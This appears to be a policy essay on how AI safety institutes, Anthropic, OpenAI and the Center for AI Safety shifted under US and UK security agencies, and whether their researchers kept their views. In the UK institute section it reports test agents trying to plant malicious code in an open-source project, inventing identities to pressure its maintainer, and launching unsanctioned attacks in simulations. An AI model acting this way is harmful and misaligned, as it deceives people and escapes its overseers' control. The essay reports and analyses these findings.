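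Dissent's *Missile Defense*, written when the subject was revived under George W. Bush, points out a drawback of relying on technical arguments: opponents who ask the government to wait until a system works "concede the principle that a working system would be a good thing". Supporters did make a moral case. A report printed beside Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics* said that about 90 scientists had signed a statement in favour of SDI, which argued that defending people from nuclear attack made "good moral sense".

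Refusing money is better evidence of sincerity than writing an article, but many signatories gave up only money they had never had or needed. The Cornell physicist David Mermin also told Physics Today that SDI funds threatened to disrupt other academic research, so the boycott also suited academic researchers. Jack Ruina, a former head of ARPA who was deeply worried about SDI's goals, objected in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* to putting pressure on colleagues who wanted the money. One scientist gave up much more. He had worked on missile defence since 1966, believing it might help to control the arms race, and in February 1987 he resigned from a major SDI contractor so he could criticise the programme. He described the effect on his family and career in The Scientist's *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars and a Good Job*.

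### Why motives are hard to read

An adviser who sincerely doubts that a weapon is ready will recommend more research and no deployment, and so will one who mainly wants research contracts. If nine in ten advisers of each kind would write a memo recommending this, a historian who thought the two motives equally likely before reading it should still think so afterwards. Now suppose the adviser publicly attacks a project he helped create, and that three in ten sincere advisers would do this but only one in twenty of those who wanted contracts. The odds that he is sincere rise to six to one.

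Garwin's letter to the senators is evidence of this second kind, but it does not refute Wilson. Wilson thinks the advisers shared an interest in military research in general, and Garwin opposed only one deployment. Evidence against Wilson would have to come from advisers who asked for less research while they still depended on it. Bethe's letter to Clinton asked for less, but he wrote it at 90, when he presumably no longer depended on it.

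An adviser can also be both sincere and useful to a contractor. A company that wants more research will hire physicists who already believe in it, so nobody has to lie or change their mind. Others, critics as well as supporters, may come to believe what suits them without noticing. *The scientists' opposition to SDI* argues that scientists' belief in mutual vulnerability made them doubt the technology of missile defence more than they otherwise would have.

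The physicist Ralph Lapp had cut his ties with all government projects before *Time* reported on his lecture against Sentinel. He still thought, much as Bethe did, that the United States should rely on its long-established policy of deterrence, so people could hold that view without a contractor's fee. Money was also not the only reason to use a theory opportunistically. Wildavsky (1969), in *The Politics of ABM*, noticed that supporters of missile defence, who had usually believed in nuclear deterrence, were now attacking the doctrine, while opponents on the left who had been sceptical of it were becoming its firmest defenders. Both sides had adopted the theory that helped them in the argument over Safeguard, and most of these people had no weapons contracts to protect.

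## What has happened to AI safety researchers inside government?

In November 2023 the American and British governments each announced an AI Safety Institute, a public body that would test the most capable AI models. The American one belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and the British one to the science and technology ministry. Both hired researchers who had worked for years on the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. Both governments have since renamed their institutes and tied them more closely to security agencies. It is fairly easy to trace how this has affected the institutes' work, but harder to tell whether it has changed the researchers' views.

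### Who joined

The best-known American recruit was Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. He had led research at OpenAI on getting language models to do what people want, then founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. In a blog post a year before his appointment, he estimated the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House economic staff. The institute started with a budget of $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

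The British institute grew faster. The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, reported on its website that it had added 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024 and had a technical team of more than 30 by May. Jade Leung, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, became its chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became its chief scientist. In October 2024 he published an essay on why he had joined and why other technical people should too.

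Self-selection probably shaped both institutes from the start, because researchers who thought government testing could reduce the danger had the most reason to apply.

### A new mission in Washington

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Lutnick wanted the centre to evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping AI systems secure.

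The institute's original mandate was to develop benchmarks for assessing risk and to promote good practice. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Lutnick told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. A tester can demonstrate that a current model helps people break into computers, but nobody can demonstrate in advance that a more capable future model will escape control. Researchers who worried mainly about loss of control therefore had a weaker case for having the centre work on it.

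The centre kept testing AI models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) points out, although many people had expected it to give up testing and promote the industry instead. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that companies often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do. Experts from other parts of government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

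The centre's publications changed more than its testing did. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results. Since the centre became CAISI, every model it names as the subject of an evaluation in NIST's news list has been Chinese, beginning with DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The centre also described its security work with American developers and published guidance on measuring AI systems. Its researchers could still find something alarming in an American model, but the public had become less likely to hear about it.

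### Burns and Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI. Burns had worked at OpenAI, where he studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and then at Anthropic. He lost the CAISI job within days, and accounts differ on whether he had started it.

Mitchell's sources told her that the department picked somebody else while Burns was still onboarding. Her article originally said that he would leave CAISI, which implied that he was already there. According to an extract in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), the Washington Post reported that he started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. MeriTalk, also relying on the Post, writes that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. These accounts could describe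 the same week, since new employees often spend their first days onboarding.

The Post's sources traced the decision to Burns's former employer, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Burns is therefore an example of selection, since the White House kept a safety researcher out of the job because of where he had worked, and he had no time in it to change his views.

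His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was also running the centre, so a researcher who disagreed with the White House still had no permanent director to defend them.

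### The June 2026 order and the halt to publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. He told three officials to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The officials were the Treasury Secretary, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect civilian networks. The NSA director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

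A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story. CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

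Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that outside researchers build on the centre's findings, and that its reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He welcomed the NSA's involvement and did not mention researchers' freedom to dissent.

The centre soon began publishing on Chinese models again. On 17 July it released a summary of its findings on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. The full version is NIST's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Six days later the centre published a joint assessment with the British of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and it later reported on GLM-5.3. In November an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), described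 the centre as having stopped publishing its research. That is too strong as a general statement, but it better describes the centre's treatment of findings about American models, which it had mostly left unpublished even before June.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares how well AI models attack a simulated company network. A complete attack took 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached 28.5. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, whereas the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The assessment details what the Chinese model can do, and also shows that some American models, which the summary doesn't name, are considerably better at breaking into computers.

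### What classification does to a dissenting researcher

Suppose an evaluator at the centre finds that an unreleased American model usually completes 28 of those 32 steps. She thinks the company should delay it, but her superiors consider it safe enough to release.

If the centre publishes the result, the researcher can resign and cite the figure in public, and outside scientists can check whether the test was fair. If her superiors merely withhold the report, she is in a weaker position because she has promised to protect the company's confidential information, but she can still explain how such tests work and why she distrusts her superiors' interpretation. If the government classifies the result, she can state her opinion but not the secret evidence for it, like a Cold War adviser with a security clearance.

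She would have trouble even showing that the government had ignored its own rules. If the capability threshold is secret, nobody outside can tell how close the model came to it, or whether officials later raised the threshold.

Some of this secrecy has a good reason: a full account of how a model broke into a network would help criminals copy the attack. But the Kimi K3 assessment gave average scores without attack instructions, so testers can publish a good deal safely.

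Treating an issue chiefly as a matter of national security, which scholars call securitisation, can also reinforce itself. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that once important information is classified, intelligence agencies can keep claiming that only they have the knowledge and clearances to do the work. He accepts that the risks are real and that some securitisation is coming anyway. He proposes keeping civilian agencies involved and building up independent testing groups, so that the government cannot claim to have all the expertise. He also thinks CAISI had already made an "unlikely return from what seemed like a deathbed" because officials alarmed about security found they needed people who were good at testing models.

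Fear can silence staff even about matters that are hardly secret, such as an office's chain of command. Two former officials told the Associated Press about the centre's new reporting arrangements but asked for anonymity to spare current staff from repercussions.

### Closer to the White House

By October 2026 the administration had renamed the centre again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

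The White House was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials into its offices. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the government made decisions about AI.

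ABC News reported that critics fear political appointees will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. In November its budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute receives.

The rules the testers work under are also hard to examine. In August, the administration finished its voluntary framework for testing new models, but it had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

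### What changed at the British institute

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

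The government's descriptions of the change are hard to reconcile. DSIT (2025), the ministry in charge of the institute, called it a "reset" in its press release, but Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *UK’s AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus*. The ministry also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned", and the newspaper's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported a wider worry that the government was moving from safety towards national security.

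The institute took on new partners at the same time. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* lists the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. A new team was to work with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. AI Now, a research group critical of the technology industry, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to advanced AI for defence.

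Judging by its posts, the institute's work changed less than the critics or the press release suggested. It published about 25 posts in the year before the change and about 70 in the twenty months after, so the monthly rate rose by more than half. Before the change, it tested models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers and planned research on loss of control. Afterwards it did more work on loss of control. It built a test of whether models could copy themselves to other computers, examined whether they would sabotage AI safety research, and made the first grants to 60 projects in a £27 million programme of research on keeping AI systems under control.

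The institute also kept studying AI's effects on society, including whether chatbots misinform voters and how they persuade people. Research on fraud and child sexual abuse material fit the new emphasis on crime. None of the earlier posts had bias in its title, so the institute seems to have lost possible future work on bias more than existing work. That is still a loss for people who think biased systems are among AI's main harms. On its home page, the AI Security Institute still says that governments should help make advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial".

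| Change | Stated task before | Stated task after | What the institute published afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, February 2025 | AI safety, with bias and free speech in scope | Serious risks with security implications, and crime | More than before, including tests of named American models |
| US, June 2025 | Benchmarks for risk, good practice | Demonstrable risks, American innovation | Guidance, and evaluations of Chinese models |
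| US, June 2026 | Testing, with public reports | Testing continues, with a separate classified process under security agencies | Evaluations of Chinese models from July, and guidance |
| US, by October 2026 | Testing under the Commerce Department | Testing, with staff reporting informally to the White House | Guidance on handling incidents, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps its users |

### Access, money and independence

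The British institute is the better evidence for the view that safety researchers gain from being close to power. Companies let it test models before release. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. A month earlier the prime minister's team had made Leung the institute's vice-chair and given her a second post, which Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) describes as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Leung joined the institute from OpenAI in its early days and now advises at the centre of government, though in a role labelled as security.

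The institute has also kept publishing findings that companies would rather not see. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. In August it had disclosed a failure of its own. During routine tests, AI agents tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer to accept it, according to Dunton (2026), *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. In October the institute published an analysis of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had behaved that way.

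Working with defence and intelligence bodies therefore does not by itself stop an institute from publishing criticism. The two countries differ in who decides what the public sees. White House officials halted reports by a civilian agency and gave the NSA's director control over sharing the classified ones. The British institute has published frequent reports on named American models throughout. British officials may find it easier than American officials to embarrass an American company, and Britain has fewer leading AI companies of its own to protect.

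A list of publications cannot show what an institute held back, though. The British institute also depends on companies to give it access voluntarily, which gives it a reason to be lenient with them. Nor does publishing findings restrain companies. The American agreements are meant to produce "voluntary product improvements", so a company can release its model despite the testers' warnings.

### Have the researchers changed their minds?

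The institutes' reports are joint documents, like the General Advisory Committee's letters, so they are poor evidence of what any one researcher believes. The British posts on loss of control show that researchers who joined to work on that danger could still do so under the new name, but not whether they now want stronger or weaker limits on AI companies than they did in 2023.

Christiano's estimate of 22 per cent and Irving's essay are useful starting points because both men published them on known dates. A later estimate from Christiano, in the same terms, would show whether he had become more or less worried. It would not show whether the job was the reason, because AI models improved enormously over the same period. Former staff could say more than serving ones, but the two who spoke to the Associated Press discussed the centre's reporting lines, not their own views.

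Repeating an anonymous staff survey after a few years would give better evidence, as it did at the European Commission. The British institute's posts from February 2024 to October 2026 do not include such a survey. It would have to include staff who had left, because otherwise any resignations over the halt to publication could look like changes of view.

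## What has happened to AI safety companies and groups working with defence agencies?

Anthropic, OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety have all warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and all have sought to work with American defence agencies. Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI models, while the Center for AI Safety is a non-profit that does research and advocacy. Unlike the Cold War advisers, most of their staff hold no government post, but defence agencies have become their customers or their audience. Dated statements show which demands each organisation kept and which it dropped. It is harder to tell what people there believe, except at Anthropic, where a lawsuit has made some private emails public.

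### Anthropic's classified work

Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought the industry was not taking safety seriously enough. In late 2024 the company put its model, Claude, on a Palantir platform that could handle information classified up to "secret". Palantir is a defence contractor. According to Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, this made Claude, by public accounts, the first large language model inside classified systems.

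The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the next two years. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version of Claude that Anthropic had made for national security customers. Pentagon security officials vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year defence contract worth up to $200 million.

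Anthropic gave these customers looser terms than it gave the public. By January 2026 they could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, gather some kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

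### The two refusals

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform for its staff and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

By then the two sides had another reason to distrust each other. On 3 January American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with help from Claude. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude, and the question alarmed the Pentagon. Anthropic denied meaning to signal disapproval, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

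Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that Claude was essential to it.

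Amodei refused on 26 February, giving a different kind of reason for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and said the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He did not object in principle to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. He thought they might "prove critical for our national defense", but considered current models too unreliable to control them and had offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable. His objection to the weapons would therefore largely disappear if the models improved enough and the Pentagon added proper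 safeguards.

The court papers show that Amodei took the same position in private. In January he told Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the negotiations, that his proposals came from knowing how the models fail, not from second-guessing the military. In a much angrier memo to his staff, which leaked in March, he described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about their new agreement as lies, and called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone and said that Anthropic had "much more in common" with the Pentagon than differences. His tone varied with his audience, but he defended the two limits to all of them, which is good evidence that he was not simply performing for the public.

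Money is a poorer test of Anthropic's sincerity. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, and the company had just raised $30 billion from investors. The supply-chain label was a bigger threat. Anthropic had refused knowing that the label was likely, and it later presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. But the dispute also brought favourable publicity. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported in March that more than a million people a day were signing up to use Claude, though it did not say why.

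### Two courts, two answers

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael was still negotiating with Amodei and wrote that "we are very close here".

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that a California judge temporarily blocked the government's action in late March. The judge ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery, and conceded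 that the model was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Its only remaining complaint was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. The judge concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech.

The appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the second law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought its motives irrelevant. Anthropic cannot turn Claude off remotely, but it shapes each new version through training, and the judges thought the Pentagon could not be expected to use old versions forever. They found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for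 supporting AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront" restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying Hegseth and becoming a security threat.

The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws, but they give critics inside the defence system very different protection. Under the California ruling, the Pentagon may choose another supplier but may not punish one for criticising it in public. Under the Washington ruling, openly insisting on limits can itself make a supplier a national security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in November that the court would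 probably agree to do so.

The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, news organisations reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using the company's new model, Mythos.

### What Anthropic gave up

On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic also dropped one of its best-known safety commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. This promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need better protection against misuse and theft.

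Version 3.0 removed that commitment. Anthropic now sets itself non-binding public safety goals and promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and said a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, such as protection against the most capable foreign intelligence services. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

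People disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken a promise. Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), pointing out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if its competitors did not make similar ones. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to him as an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. Both can be right, since the written policy allowed changes that staff may have played down in conversation.

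The timing made some people suspect that the Pentagon was responsible for the change. Anthropic denied any connection, though Gizmodo's *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols* found it "hard not to read the change in that light". The denial is probably true. Hegseth wanted control over how the military used Claude, and a pledge to pause training did not limit such use. Anthropic also published a safety roadmap and its first risk report with the new policy, which it is unlikely to have written within hours of the ultimatum. Competition is a better explanation. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no robust commitment against releasing models they considered highly dangerous either. The Pentagon may still have had an indirect influence, because the administration putting pressure on Anthropic was also resisting AI regulation.

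Anthropic loosened its terms of use for national security customers, then privately agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions when the Pentagon asked. The public argument was about two prohibitions, not these concessions, so it made Anthropic look more rigid than it had been.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI started with a stricter rule than Anthropic and abandoned it. Until January 2024, its usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses. It then removed that phrase but still barred people from using its models to develop weapons or harm others. In June 2024, it appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, to its board. Later that year, it began working with the defence company Anduril to combine its models with Anduril's data on drone threats (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI's hire of former Pentagon official Dan Driscoll is part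 of 'trend'*).

On 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. These terms resemble Anthropic's two limits but may be much weaker. Anthropic wanted to prohibit some surveillance that is currently legal, and a supplier that only requires the Pentagon to follow existing law would still allow that surveillance. In March OpenAI amended the agreement and said it now prohibited domestic surveillance, but the Center for AI Safety reported that sceptics thought the wording was vague enough to allow it.

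On 13 March some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief "in their personal capacities" supporting Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, in the Washington case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In Hirschman's terms this was voice without exit, since they objected in public but kept their jobs. This suggests that working for a defence supplier had not silenced them, though the docket does not show how many of their colleagues agreed.

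In November OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army Secretary two months earlier, as a senior counsellor on national security. Gwanhoo Lee of American University told Rogelberg that OpenAI was continuing a trend of hiring significant officials to strengthen its relationship and business with the government. By changing who works there, such hires can make OpenAI more favourable to military work even if none of its safety researchers change their minds.

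These hires also cannot explain why OpenAI dropped its original ban, because it did so before it appointed Nakasone, partnered with Anduril or made its agreement with the Pentagon. The prospect of defence work may still have been a reason.

### The Center for AI Safety turns to security

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It did not specify how governments should reduce the risk, which helps explain why so many people could agree to it.

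In March 2025 the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had recently won a defence contract. They argued that rival powers could prevent one another from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by threatening sabotage.

If China learned that an American project was close to building superintelligent AI, and feared that the United States would use it to dominate China, it could hack the project's computers or, if that failed, bomb its data centres. American leaders would expect this and hold back, and Chinese leaders would hold back for fear of American sabotage. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It needs no treaty, but each country has to be able to monitor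 the other's progress and damage its project, and each has to believe that the other would risk a war to do so.

The strategy calls for countries to refrain from building the most dangerous systems, whereas the 2023 statement called only for them to make the risk a priority, so it would be hard to say the centre softened its position. But the centre changed whom it expected to do the restraining. Readers of the statement could have imagined scientists, legislators or diplomats in charge, while the strategy relies on spies to watch foreign laboratories and on armed forces to threaten them.

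The centre moved closer to these institutions in June 2026, when it founded the Frontier Security Institute in Washington. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) described the institute as a "translation layer" between AI developers and the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. The institute was meant to help officials "acquire, govern, and utilize" advanced AI, so it would promote military use as well as restraint. Hendrycks said that "frontier AI is now a national security technology". The institute's director, Isaac Harris, had served in the Navy for 23 years and advised the Secretary of Defense on China. The other senior staff named in the announcement came from the Commerce Department, RAND and the Red Cross movement, and it mentions no earlier work on AI safety by any of them.

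In its March newsletter, the centre criticised the Pentagon, saying that Hegseth's wider ban on business with Anthropic exceeded his authority. It also criticised Anthropic for dropping its safety commitment and warned of "a race to the bottom". But this was three months before it founded an institute that would depend on the Pentagon's goodwill. How openly it criticises the next such Pentagon decision will be better evidence of its independence.

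| Organisation and subject | Earlier position | Later position | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited in its Pentagon terms | Refused to allow it, February 2026 | None |
| Anthropic, fully autonomous weapons | Prohibited in its Pentagon terms | Refused to allow them with current models, February 2026 | None |
| Anthropic, other military uses | Several restrictions | Agreed to drop most, from autumn 2025 | Softened |
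| Anthropic, pausing development | Committed to it in September 2023 | Removed the commitment, February 2026 | Softened |
| OpenAI, military use | Banned until January 2024 | Supplied the Pentagon with stated limits, from February 2026 | Softened |
| Center for AI Safety, extinction risk | Called it a global priority, May 2023 | Proposed deterrence in 2025 and founded a security institute in 2026 | New method, similar aim |

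### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of AI Now think that safety companies and groups can weaken military safety even if they keep their promises. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), the two argue that these organisations have borrowed the terms of safety engineering and given them looser meanings.

They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the wartime bomb project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate how often a machine would kill people, and the public and its representatives should decide how many deaths were acceptable. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

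Engineers then design the system to meet a numerical limit on failures. On one common scale, a safety system at the highest of four levels may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and one at the lowest level may fail up to once in ten. A language model that answered 95 per cent of questions correctly would reach only the lowest level, even if the questions closely resembled its military job, which they usually do not. Khlaaf and West compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a specific design against specific requirements and have no general test for all vehicles.

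Engineers use the term "safety case" for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting. Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies apply the term to much vaguer claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or giving a probability. A military official who sees the familiar term may wrongly assume that the model has met the usual standard. They think talk of extinction and of a race with China makes this worse by making fast adoption seem more important than careful testing.

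Amodei's refusal on autonomous weapons partly answers this criticism, because he rejected a specific use and said the models were too unreliable for it. But he did not say what failure rate would be acceptable, and the decision remained with a company and a government department, not the public.

Khlaaf and West were less convincing when they dismissed as speculative the dangerous capabilities that AI companies test for. By 2026 government testers had seen American models complete most of a simulated cyberattack. A traditional safety case for a model approved to summarise documents might never have examined that ability. The Pentagon needs both traditional safety cases and tests for dangerous capabilities.

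### Did the warnings strengthen the Pentagon's hand?

When *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Anton Leicht objected to its assumption that security agencies were bound to take control of AI. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, he pointed out that defence contracts for AI were still a tiny part of the military budget. Trump had also recently promoted a $500 billion investment in computing for OpenAI almost entirely as a civilian project.

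Leicht thought that many people had an incentive to predict a security takeover anyway. AI companies could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, and defence contractors could attract investors. Safety advocates could appeal to Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product but might want to make a strategic one safer. Other organisations would then plan and spend based on the prediction, which would help it come true. He warned that this would be hard to reverse.

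The Frontier Security Institute fits this argument, but events also support a simpler explanation, that AI became useful to the military sooner than Leicht expected. In March 2025 he called its military uses "comparatively marginal", and ten months later American forces reportedly used Claude in the Venezuela raid. A security takeover would look the same whether a prediction had caused it or had merely been correct. Leicht's argument would have stronger support if officials gave the advocates' warnings as their reason for taking control.

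The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* claims that something like this happened to Anthropic. AI companies had spent years comparing their technology to nuclear weapons and asking for controls on its spread. If AI really is that powerful, the essay argues, an elected government has a stronger claim to control it than a private company does. On this view, Anthropic had itself made the case for letting the government take over decisions about Claude.

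The documents support this only in part. In his memo justifying the supply-chain label, Michael wrote less about the power of AI than about the supplier, which he called "a hostile party" that might alter or disable its model during a war. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues similarly that a supplier able to withhold critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. That argument would apply equally to a company that made jet engines, and it does not depend on a belief in superintelligence.

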